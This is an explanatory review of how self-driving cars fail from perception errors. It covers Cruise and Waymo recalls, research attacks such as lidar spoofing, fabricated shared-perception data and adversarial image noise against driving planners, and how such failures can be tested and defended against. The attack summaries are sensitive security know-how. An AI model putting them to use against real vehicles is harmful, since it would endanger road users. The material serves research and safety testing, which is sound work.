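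In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car collided with an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* states that the software could inaccurately predict the movement of articulated vehicles in rare circumstances. According to The Drive's *Cruise Recalls All of Its Autonomous Cars After Bus Crash*, the car had predicted the bus's movement from its front section, which the car could no longer see. Cruise updated the software on all affected cars within two days.

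In October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car, which also hit her. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, summarises the investigation by the engineering firm Exponent. The car detected the first collision but then failed to locate the pedestrian, who was on the ground with only her legs in view of the lidar. It misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. As a result, it did not make an emergency stop where it was, and Cruise says it pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her.

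Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the original accident, so the perception errors matter mainly for what the car did afterwards. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision detection software in 950 units.

Two collisions in Phoenix show why failures are not independent. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards, at an angle to the tow truck and partly in the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to incorrect prediction of how the towed pickup would move. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one.

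Waymo describes such encounters as exceptionally rare. Both cars ran the same software and met the same unusual vehicle, so the second collision is much less surprising than if the failures had been independent. If each car had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing in such an encounter, the chance of both failing would be one in a trillion. The recall covered 444 vehicles with that software. For a fleet, the important probability is how often a difficult situation arises, because many cars may then fail in the same way.

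The report on the Phoenix collisions does not say that the detector misplaced the pickup. A planner can receive a vehicle's current position accurately and still fail because the software mispredicts how the vehicle will move. A score that compares only the current boxes with the true ones would not include that error.

More recent Waymo recalls mostly concern what the car does after it has recognised a situation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that yielded to a school bus but could then set off too early because the software concluded that they were blocking the bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down without stopping after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road. Perception may have played a larger part in the problem described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*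 (July 2026). Cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

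## Could an attacker cause them on purpose?

None of the crashes in the official reports involved an attack. To cause one deliberately with adversarial perception errors, an attacker would need a high-scoring object list that makes the planner fail and a way to make the car's perception system produce it. Sadeghi and colleagues wrote their errors directly into the planner's input, so they showed only that such lists exist.

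### Existence and realisability

Let u stand for anything the attacker does to the car's sensors or to the data it receives, and f(s, u) for the perceived scenes that result. The two claims are then:

Existence: some ŷ has m(ŷ, y) > α and r(τ) < 0

Realisability: some u within the attacker's power has m(f(s, u), y) > α and r(τ) < 0

Realisability is a stronger condition than existence, because a harmful list may exist that f never outputs, whatever the attacker does. Nascimento and colleagues point out that different kinds of interference can produce the same error, such as a missing or misplaced object. A developer can therefore test a planner by editing its object list without modelling what caused the error.

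An attacker first needs some influence over what the car perceives. The most direct route is through the car's internal network. Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues assume such access in *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, and falsify the car's estimate of its own position during a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. An error of roughly 20 to 25 centimetres reduced the share of successful runs from 51.6% to 24%. The planner already failed in almost half of the runs without an attack, so this is weak evidence about a well-tuned one. The team acknowledges that an intruder with that much access could also interfere with the driving more directly, but a small position error is harder to distinguish from noise than direct interference.

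An attacker outside the car has to cause these errors through the car's sensors or through data it accepts from others, and has to time them correctly. The Five AI search can repeat the same drive with the same traffic, but an attacker on the road sees each situation once and has to predict how the planner will respond.

The attacker needs more control for some lists than for others. The left-turn list requires dozens of carefully misplaced boxes, but the crude deletions that the search started from only require one car to disappear for a while. In four of the five scenarios, these deletions had an NDS between 0.89 and 0.95, so an attacker who could hide the right car at the right moment might produce a fairly high-scoring failure without fine control.

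An attacker can hide objects from a lidar at realistic speeds. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues interfered with the lidar of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. But a car that vanishes from the lidar data may still be visible to a camera, so it may stay on the object list.

### What stops an error on the way to the brakes

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph that traces its path through the errors it causes in each module to the physical outcome. Each link in the graph has a condition that must hold for the error to pass to the next point, such as the error lasting for several frames or appearing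 close to the car.

One example is an attack that makes a lidar detect a vehicle that isn't there. In the direct path through the graph, the phantom appears just ahead and the car brakes. This is often impractical because a nearby vehicle returns a dense pattern of laser points that is hard to fake. In the other path, a moving phantom appears further away, the tracker follows it, and the prediction module predicts that it will enter the car's path, so the car may brake. The attacker must keep the false signal consistent over many frames.

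Combining sensors is one of the most important of several steps that can stop an error, but only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review had been tested against it. It doesn't always work, since some attacks affect two sensors at once or distort one sensor so that it dominates the combined result. Trackers correct brief errors, so many attacks have to succeed in frame after frame while the distance, angle and light change. An error far from the car's path usually has no immediate effect, and a misjudged speed or direction matters only in certain traffic situations.

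Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the details of the driving software. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that Baidu's Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects before predicting their movement, and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. Research systems that simply connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor lack these safeguards.

Tracking and prediction can also help an attacker by turning a small error in a vehicle's position into a large error about where it is going. The graphs show which paths are plausible but don't include probabilities. Of the 15 security researchers who assessed the method, only 53% approved of how it represents uncertainty.

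### From a harmful error to a physical scene

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, looked for harmful perception errors that an attacker could physically produce. They placed ordinary objects around a parked car so that a passing car's lidar-based system would misjudge the parked car's position and predict that it was about to pull out. They first computed position errors that would cause this prediction. Real objects may not be able to reproduce those errors exactly, so they then searched for arrangements that came close.

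In tests with a real car driving at 5 to 10 km/h, the attack changed the planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 trials. Random arrangements did so in none of 10 trials. The planning software ran on data recorded during these drives, so the car did not brake or swerve in response.

The attack depended on placing objects precisely. In one setting it worked in all five trials, but in only three when the objects were 10 centimetres out of place and in one when they were 30 centimetres out. It also assumed that the attacker knew the victim's software in detail and that the system detected objects by lidar alone. Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that Apollo would predict no movement for the parked car. Lou and colleagues don't report perception scores, so it is unclear how good the detector's output would have looked to a developer.

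### Cars that share what they perceive

The closest case to an adversarial perception error that an attacker can produce comes from collaborative perception, in which cars exchange sensing data by radio. This lets a car learn about road users that its own sensors can't see, but it also makes the car rely on data from strangers. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) attacked systems in which each car sends a map of numerical features computed by a neural network, and the receiving car combines these maps before it detects objects.

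The attacker controls one of the participating cars, which has a valid identity, so authentication doesn't stop the attack. The attacker sends falsified data that shift the perceived position of a real vehicle near the victim, and updates the plan in every frame as the traffic changes. The victim may brake for no reason if a car in the next lane appears to drift sideways, or brake too late if a vehicle blocking the lane appears to be outside it.

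Zhang, Zhang and Mao limit the intended shift to 0.5 metres in each frame. This limit sets what counts as a small error, as the perception score does in the Five AI study and pixel distance does for adversarial images. They chose it because existing defences check for larger disagreements, such as a car that appears or disappears, whereas a box that moves half a metre still overlaps most of its original area.

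Such errors would barely affect NDS. If every box were just under half a metre out of place but otherwise perfect, the score would be about 0.95, and if only one car were affected, it would be close to 1. However, Zhang, Zhang and Mao don't report NDS, and their attack doesn't always produce exactly the intended shift.

In some respects the limit is stricter than a score. It applies to the targeted vehicle in every frame, so averaging can't hide a large error, and it doesn't allow the attacker to delete the vehicle. But it doesn't restrict how the error changes over time. Suppose the shift grows steadily from zero to half a metre over three frames, a tenth of a second apart, so that the vehicle appears to move sideways at 2.5 m/s. If the tracker uses that speed and the predictor projects it forward, the predicted position will be wrong by an average of 3 metres over the next 2 seconds.

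The paper reports an average prediction error of almost 10 metres for its strongest attack on simulated data. However, its more detailed analysis describes about 9 metres as the error the attacker aimed for and gives the median error achieved as about 3 metres, so the 3-metre figure is safer to use.

These predictions came from recorded traffic, in which the victim could not react. The team therefore also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, where the victim drove on what it perceived:

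| Attack | Cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A car in the next lane appears to move in | 12 | Unnecessary braking in 9 |
| A stopped vehicle appears to be out of the lane | 10 | Delayed braking in 4 |

When braking was delayed, the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. At least two runs ended in an impact, at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. Unnecessary braking reduced the victim's speed by an average of 11.7 km/h.

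Because there were so few cases, the 95% interval for the rate of delayed braking runs from about 12% to 74%. The cases were also not a random sample of traffic, and the attack did not always cause braking when the team repeated a run on a road where it had seemed to work. The failed attacks show several of the barriers from the 2025 review. In one run, the stopped vehicle returned to its true position on the list in a frame the attacker had not altered. In another, the false intrusion was too far ahead for the planner to respond.

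### Detecting a half-metre lie

Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested three existing defences against these gradual attacks, along with PoseGuard, a defence of their own. They set each one to raise a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, so a method that guessed at random would also detect 5% of attacks:

| Defence | What it checks | Detected, simulated data | Detected, real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Whether cars agree on which areas are occupied | 5–13% | 6–7% |
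| LUCIA | Differences between complete feature maps | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | Each car's influence on the combined map | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | Differences around one important object | 58–84% | 49–53% |

LUCIA and MADE fail for much the same reason NDS can miss a dangerous error. The attack changes less than 0.04% of the locations on the map, so a measure over the whole map dilutes the change. PoseGuard first selects objects that could affect the car's plan, then checks for each one whether the combined data disagree with the car's own sensors. If they do, it compares the data each participant sent about the area around that object. In the CARLA tests, it detected the attack in all 22 runs.

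A false-alarm rate of 5% would be too high for continuous use. If PoseGuard made its final comparison for one object ten times a second, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. The first two stages should make that comparison much rarer, but the detection rates don't show by how much. PoseGuard also only detects the manipulation, and the team doesn't say what the car should do next. Ignoring all shared data would stop the attack, but the car would then miss the hidden road users that sharing is meant to reveal. Zhang, Zhang and Mao say their defence reduces the attacker's success but is not a cure.

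### From simulation to the road

The shared-perception study includes a rare comparison of one perception network on simulated and real-world recordings. On simulated data, the attack brought the other vehicle's predicted path within 3 metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of scenarios, depending on what the attacker knew. On real-world data, it did so in 7% to 11%, or three to five of about 45 scenarios. Differences in the recorded traffic may explain part of the gap. PoseGuard also performed worse on the real-world data, so simulation seems to have overstated the effectiveness of both the attack and the defence.

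In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars. Most of the studies relied on datasets or simulation, and only some included physical tests. Only six attacked sensor fusion, the stage that combines data from different sensors. Several others recommended fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they studied.

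The software in commercial cars may differ from the academic systems in these experiments. Zhang, Zhang and Mao used open-source components and caution that industrial systems may have defences that their makers don't disclose. Extra checks and smoothing would probably stop some attacks that work in a research system, but we can't tell how many from the published success rates. The collaborative attack applies only to cars that accept perception data from other vehicles. For cars that rely on their own sensors, the evidence is limited to attacks that hide, invent or displace objects, and none of these studies reproduced one of Five AI's object lists through a car's sensors.

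## Do end-to-end driving systems have the same weakness?

An adversarial perception error is a list of objects, so it only applies to a planner that takes such a list as input. Many newer research systems are end-to-end, meaning that engineers train them as a single network from the sensors to the plan, and Sadeghi and colleagues leave these out. End-to-end systems can also score well and then crash, but the misleading score is often for the plan rather than for perception.

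### Two designs

*RobustE2E* (2024), a study of how noise affects end-to-end driving systems, divides them into two groups. In the first, the network has internal stages for detection, prediction and planning, and engineers train all the stages together to produce a good plan. UniAD was the first to combine the full set of tasks this way, and VAD and SparseDrive are later examples. In the second group, the network goes directly from sensor data to a driving decision, without separate training for perception or prediction.

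Even the first design has no object list like Five AI's. UniAD's stages pass queries to each other. Each query is a vector of numbers that stands for a road user or a piece of the map. A developer can decode the queries into boxes and compute an NDS. But moving a decoded box wouldn't change the plan, because the planning stage works from the queries.

The experiments on both designs use research models, which may differ from the software in commercial cars. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) cites models from Waymo and Nvidia as evidence that generative planners have reached commercial systems, but a company can develop a model without using it to drive its cars.

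### Noise at every stage

In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked UniAD at five points: the camera images, and the internal features for road users, the map, the other vehicles' predicted motion and the ego vehicle's own intentions. They started with random noise at each point, ran the whole network, and adjusted all the noise together to increase

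L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan − (weighted size of the noise)

Each L is the error of one task. They repeated this ten times per batch of recordings, keeping the noise within fixed limits, and compared the result with two attacks that alter only the images:

| Attack on UniAD | Tracking recall | Planning error (m) | Planned collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.449 | 1.09 | 0.32% |
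| One noise pattern for all images | 0.095 | 1.31 | 0.45% |
| Noise tailored to each image | 0.051 | 2.90 | 2.27% |
| Noise at every stage | 0.051 | 5.37 | 4.33% |

These attacks make perception fail badly along with the plan, so they are not adversarial perception errors. But the table shows that tracking recall and planning error are only loosely related. The single noise pattern hid most of the road users that UniAD normally tracks, but raised the planning error by only 22 centimetres. The last two attacks resulted in the same tracking recall as each other, yet one produced almost twice the planning error of the other.

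A closer counterpart to the Five AI search would raise the planning error while keeping the other errors low:

maximise L_plan − λ · (L_track + L_map + L_motion)

Here λ sets how strictly the attack must preserve the earlier stages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded damage to every task, so their results don't show how good UniAD's perception could look while its plan fails.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked inputs. A version built for end-to-end driving networks adds noise at every stage and adjusts how much each stage counts as training proceeds. On nuScenes it does 5 to 10% better than common forms of adversarial training. That figure compares two kinds of defence, so it doesn't measure how much of the damage either one prevents.

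*RobustE2E* reports that adding noise to a single stage also harms every later task, so the planning stage can do little to recover from earlier mistakes. The same study found the multi-stage design considerably more robust than a simpler one, but it compared only two models.

### Deleting objects inside the network

A tester can still copy the first step of the Five AI search, which removes one object at a time. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive. They replaced the query for one object with an average or empty one and measured how far the plan moved. They then estimated, from the object's position, speed and class, how plausible it was that the object could affect the car at all. Leaving out a term for differences between driving conditions, their score for a suspicious dependence is

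influence × (1 − plausibility)

with both values between 0 and 1. A roadside object with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0 scores 0.9. A car directly ahead with the same influence and a plausibility of 0.9 scores 0.09, and a separate rule prevents the method from flagging such clearly relevant objects.

On average, relevant objects changed SparseDrive's plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant object changed it as much as a relevant one did.

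This is a problem for perception metrics that give weight only to physically dangerous errors, because with a learned planner, a mistake about an object well outside the car's path could also change the plan. Guo, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such changes cause crashes. Their estimate of plausibility also uses SparseDrive's own boxes, so if the network wrongly places a stopped car outside the lane, the audit may treat that car as irrelevant too.

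### Training the detection stage for safety

If the stages share one training process, a better detection objective might improve the plan as well. Liao and colleagues tested this by adding EC-IoU, their overlap measure that favours the near side of an object, to SparseDrive's detection training. They kept the other training objectives the same and averaged the results over ten training runs:

| Detection training | NDS | Average plan displacement (m) | Planned collisions |
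|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.43 | 0.59 | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 0.60 | 0.086% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 0.60 | 0.078% |

The strongest version reduced the collision rate by nearly 30% but lowered NDS by about one point. A developer who chose among the three versions by NDS, or by how closely the planned path matched the human driver's, would have picked the one with the most planned collisions.

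The absolute change is small. If the rate refers to the 6,019 keyframes of the nuScenes validation set, the number of plans containing a collision fell from about seven to about five. The published averages don't include the spread between training runs, which matters with so few collisions. The test also used recorded traffic, and the car never drove its plan, so the 30% reduction is evidence of better short-term plans but not yet of fewer crashes.

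*CriticalScenes* (2026) keeps UniAD's perception fixed and retrains its motion and planning stages on generated examples of how to avoid a collision. A developer who finds an adversarial perception error would want something similar, since the fault may lie in the planner's response.

### Planners without an object list

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. In each planner, a network turns the camera images into a map of visual features, a second part scores each candidate path from those features, and the car takes the highest-scoring one. One of the four, GTRS-Dense, chooses from 16,384 paths. None of the planners has a separate final geometric check to reject a path that hits something.

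The system's final choice of path can switch abruptly. If a safe path scores 2.0 and an unsafe one 1.8, an attack only has to change the difference by a little over 0.2 to make the system choose the unsafe path. This resembles the decision thresholds of a modular planner, except that the attack doesn't have to change the position of any object in a list of detected objects.

The attack could alter each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Bouzidi and colleagues compared two goals under this limit. One attack pushed the visual features as far as possible from their normal values, and the other pushed the plan towards driving forward regardless of traffic, leaving the road or braking suddenly. These are the shares of scenes with an at-fault collision:

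| Planner | No attack | Attack on the features | Attack on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

The attack on the features targets perception more directly, but it barely affected DiffusionDrive. So the size of a perception error is a poor guide to its danger here too, even when a tester measures the error inside the network instead of on a list of boxes.

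The attacker in this experiment knows the network completely and can alter the camera feed directly. Bouzidi and colleagues also pasted a printed-style patch onto vehicles in the recorded images. A single patch used for all scenes raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. They did not test a physical patch on a road.

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras of two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, driving in CARLA. They simulated blur from sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital noise that creates ghost objects. The driving score fell by up to 99%, although the lidar data remained correct, and attacking only some frames was enough to cause severe failures. The test used a single route of 1.1 kilometres. Blurred or striped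 images are clearly poor inputs, so these crashes are less surprising than one caused by a nearly perfect object list.

### When the score belongs to the plan

If an end-to-end system doesn't output a perceived scene ŷ, a perception metric m(ŷ, y) can't be computed. The nearest substitute is an open-loop planning score, which rates each planned path by comparing it with a recording. The equivalent of an adversarial perception error would be a drive in which the plans score highly but the car still crashes.

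The oldest such score is displacement, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven systems that also had scores from Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop tests in CARLA. UniAD had the smallest displacement, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score with a displacement of 0.92 metres. The rank correlation between displacement and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always go with better driving. The correlation was not statistically significant, so displacement failed to predict driving in this sample. With only seven systems, though, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.5, so a real relationship could still exist.

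One reason is that a planner can match a human driver's path for three seconds without any perception input. Guo, Chen and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' finding that removing this input barely changes the usual open-loop results on nuScenes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that, in the same work, a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best systems of the time.

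Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the human driver brakes at 1.25 m/s² for a stopped car. A planner that ignores the stopped car and keeps its speed is 5.6 metres too far ahead after three seconds. If only one scene in 50 requires such braking, and the error at three seconds is half a metre in all the others, the average error rises only from 0.5 to about 0.6 metres, even though the planner would hit every stopped car.

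The deletion test showed that SparseDrive's plans do respond to other road users, so a high score without perception doesn't prove that a planner ignores what it perceives. But when Guo, Chen and colleagues removed the irrelevant objects that had influenced SparseDrive's plans, the standard open-loop results changed by less than 0.1 metres. Displacement is therefore a poor guide to which objects a plan depends on.

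### A safety-aware planning score

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks each four-second plan for safety instead of comparing it with a human driver's path:

PDMS = C × D × (5T + 2F + 5P) / 12

C is the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying on the driveable surface, T for keeping a safe time to collision, F for comfort and P for progress. Because C multiplies everything else, a planned collision can reduce the score for that scene to zero. NDS has no such rule. But a rare collision can go unnoticed in the average PDMS over many scenes.

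For eight systems with complete results, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found these rank correlations with the closed-loop driving score:

| NAVSIM score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Driveable surface | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Collisions | 0.45 |

The low correlation for collisions, 0.45, is hard to interpret, partly because the driving score also rewards finishing the route. A car that avoids every collision but gets stuck does badly. The eight collision scores were also all between 97.8 and 99.5, so there was little variation to correlate. With eight systems, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The study doesn't compare collisions in one test with collisions in the other, which is the comparison that would matter most for safety.

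SafeDrive is the clearest exception to the trend. It scored best of the eight for collisions, driveable surface and time to collision, but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute its closed-loop result to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the test protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

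They also suggest that small deviations build up over a long route, which a four-second plan cannot reveal. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker link between offline errors and closed-loop driving than earlier studies had. They improved the correlation by 13% when they gave more weight to errors made while the network was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and recording how much its answers varied. A network that is consistently wrong would give similar answers each time, so this weighting could miss its mistakes.

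As with NDS, a strong correlation across systems doesn't rule out a high-scoring drive that ends in a crash. None of these studies searched for the highest-scoring series of plans that leads to a crash, so none has a result comparable to Five AI's left-turn result.

### Searching without an interface

Such a search would be harder than the original. Sadeghi and colleagues could describe an error in one car's position, heading and presence with four numbers, while a colour image of 1,600 by 900 pixels contains 4.3 million. They could also score 100 changed object lists before simulating one. With an end-to-end system, a tester has to run each changed image through the network to find out what the plan is. A perception error model can't replace the camera either, because it produces boxes and the network takes images as input.

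An object list also helps engineers understand a crash. If the list omits a car for two seconds, they can see the mistake and decide whether to improve the detector or the planner. An end-to-end network may leave no similar record when a pattern of pixels makes it choose another path. The first design keeps some of this advantage because engineers can decode its queries.

Attacks on end-to-end systems change the camera images, so the network's own perception produces the failure. The Five AI attacks skip this step, which makes them less informative in this respect.

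Another way to search for failures is to change the traffic, which works for any design. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD in normal traffic, where both scored above 0.8 on two driving measures, and then among vehicles that behaved adversarially, where their performance dropped notably. In one example, UniAD planned an evasive movement but still collided, while VAD didn't try to avoid the other vehicle. We can't tell from this result alone whether either network had perceived that vehicle correctly.

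## How should autonomous vehicles be tested in light of this?

A simple pass mark for the detector, such as an NDS of 0.9, would not have worked as a safety test in the Five AI study. BEVFusion's ordinary score for cars is, by a rough estimate, just under 0.9, so the pass mark would reject much of its normal output. It would also accept eight of the ten failing lists from the searches for high NDS and NDS-t, and a pass mark of 0.97 would still accept two.

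Simulating the planner with the detector's typical mistakes is a better test, but it can miss the same failures. The Five AI car completed 100 such drives in each scenario without a collision, but the search then found errors that made it crash in all five. The search also took fewer drives, about 50 for a scenario in which one other car matters. With random sampling, nearly all the drives contain only errors that the planner handles easily.

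Sadeghi and colleagues give another reason to search, which is that every error model leaves something out. A random test relies on the model for both the kinds of error and how often they occur. A search that maximises a perception score doesn't use the error model, so the crashes it finds don't depend on the model being right.

### Fuzzing a planner

Fuzzing is a way to find bugs without knowing where they are. A fuzzer changes an input at random, runs the software on the result and checks whether the software fails. Many fuzzers also keep the most promising inputs and change them further. In the Five AI search, the driving rule defines a failure and the perception score determines which changes to keep. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend that developers add this kind of worst-case analysis to their other tests.

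The team reports that the failures are often easy to interpret and can reveal weaknesses in the planner's algorithm that surprise engineers. They suggest using these failures to refine the planner, by hand if necessary, but don't report having improved a planner this way.

An engineer could look for the cause of a failure by replaying the drive and correcting one part of the system at a time. If the car no longer crashes when the engineer replaces the tracker's speed estimates with the true speeds but leaves the misplaced boxes as they were, those estimates are probably at fault. If the planner still turns across an oncoming car when the list is wrong by only 20 centimetres, its safety margin is probably too small.

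After repairing a planner, a developer should repeat the whole search and check whether the highest score of any failing list has fallen. Software engineers usually rerun a failing input after each repair, but passing that test is weak evidence here. Small random changes to the Five AI attacks usually prevented the crash, so almost any change to the planner might also prevent it without fixing the underlying weakness.

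### A sequence of tests

Each of the following tests answers a different question. The costs come from the experiments described earlier and would differ for another system.

| Test | Question | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception score | Is the detector accurate on average? | Minutes, with labelled recordings | Which errors matter to this planner |
| Sampled errors | Does the planner cope with typical mistakes? | 100 simulated drives per scenario | Failures in fewer than about 3% of drives |
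| Worst-case search | Can a small or plausible error cause a crash? | About 50 simulated drives per scenario | How often the detector would make that error |
| Probability estimate | How often would errors cause a crash? | About 1,000 simulated drives for one braking scenario | Whatever the error model omits, such as long misses |
| Closed-loop test with simulated sensors | Does the complete system drive safely? | Three days for one detector on 36 routes | Differences from real sensors and drivers |
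| Track and road tests | Does the real car drive safely? | Vehicles, staff and some risk to people | Situations that the fleet has not yet met |

It makes sense to run the quick tests first, because they remove poor detectors and obvious planner faults before the slow simulations begin. The worst-case search can also help estimate the probability of failure. Structural reliability engineers often look for the most likely way a structure can fail, called the design point, and estimate the total failure probability from the region around it. A tester could similarly start importance sampling from the most likely failing list. This works well if one type of failure accounts for most of the risk, but it can badly underestimate the risk if there are thousands of unrelated types.

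Road tests can't replace the earlier stages, because ruling out a very rare failure takes millions of encounters, and the count starts again if an update changes the relevant behaviour. But only real driving can show which errors the detector makes and how long they last. Testers should add the errors recorded on the road to the error model, so that the next round of simulation includes them.

### Injecting one kind of error at a time

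A tester can also insert each kind of error systematically and compare the damage, an approach that falls between random sampling and a search for the worst case. Nascimento and colleagues built a framework that does this by changing the information passed from perception to control. In their simulation, a self-driving car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. The self-driving car's controller predicts when the junction will be free and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of a gap.

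The team ran 8,695 drives without inserted errors and 9,661 with them, all on a laptop. Even without inserted errors, the simulated sensors were noisy and a little over 1% of drives ended in a collision. These are the odds of a collision for each kind of error, relative to those drives:

| Inserted error | Relative odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing car missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
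| Everything in a 40° to 60° sector missing | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| All positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| A phantom car | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| All distances to the junction scaled by the same factor | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

Errors of the same type can differ widely from these averages. Rotating the positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while one of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference. Removing the first crossing car or adding a phantom in its place raised the odds sixfold, but doing the same with the third car reduced them to a quarter. A developer who ranks errors only by type could therefore overlook a dangerous case within a type that is fairly harmless on average.

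The scaling error may be the least harmful because the team kept the factor the same throughout a drive. The position error therefore shrinks to zero as a car reaches the junction. If the controller calculates speed from the changing positions, the speed is wrong by the same factor, so the predicted arrival time is still correct. A position error that changed from moment to moment could be much more harmful.

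Nascimento and colleagues also report that the inserted errors brought the vehicles closer together, but the errors alone can't explain the size of this effect, so something else must have differed between the drives assigned a permanent error and the normal ones. Each drive assigned a permanent error had a 1% to 50% chance of containing it, settled at the start of the drive, and on average only about 18% of these drives did. Even if the vehicles had touched in every drive with an error, the average minimum distance would have fallen from the normal 8.6 metres by about 1.6 metres, which is less than the reported 1.73.

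The collision results are more credible, because the odds of a collision were not significantly different from normal when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%, and rose steadily at higher probabilities. The results probably understate the danger of an error that does occur, since many of the drives contained none. They also apply to only one junction and one simple controller, and the ranking could be different for a planner that overtakes or merges.

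### Asking the planner where an object would matter

A tester can also start from the planner and ask where a missed object would change its action. Pham Cong and colleagues developed their method of placing hypothetical objects in front of the car to save computation during driving, since examining every camera image in full detail is expensive. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a detector on a small, low-resolution copy of the image and let the planner choose an action.
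2. Use hypothetical objects to map where an unseen object would change that action.
3. Examine those parts of the image at higher resolution, along with the detected objects that justify the current action.
4. Let the planner choose again, and repeat until there is nothing new to examine.

The tests used three driving datasets and a controller that chooses between keeping its speed, slowing down and braking hard. In 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, the controller chose the same action with this method as with a full high-resolution analysis, although the method used only about a quarter of the pixels. The method helped most when the first pass had missed the object that determined how hard to brake. In those frames, the actions matched 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% when the detector used slightly more pixels spread evenly over the image.

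The two actions are also proven to match whenever certain conditions hold. In a braking controller, for example, the single object that requires the hardest braking must determine the action. The detector must also find the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, which is only approximately true in practice. The guarantee covers only agreement with the high-resolution detector, so if that detector also misses a car, the method can make the same mistake.

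Testers could use the map to extend the Five AI search, which begins by deleting cars from a scenario. The map would show where an additional car would change the planner's decision, and the tester could write a new scenario with a car there. A black-box planner has to run once per grid point, which means 600 runs for an area 60 metres long and 10 metres wide with points 1 metre apart. The map only shows that the decision would change, so the tester still has to simulate the drive to find out whether missing the car leads to a crash.

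### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

Closed-loop tests need other road users, whose behaviour affects which collisions a tester sees. *AETHER* rebuilds recorded drives as 3D scenes and generates new camera and lidar data as the car under test leaves the recorded path. In reactive mode, the other vehicles keep to their recorded routes and speeds until something blocks them, then brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

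Replacing replayed traffic with reactive traffic cut the collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9 in 656 drives, while at-fault collisions did not change significantly. In replayed traffic, the collisions that were not the planner's fault usually happened because the car had left the recorded path and a replayed vehicle drove into it. Sudden stops explain few of these collisions, since only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s².

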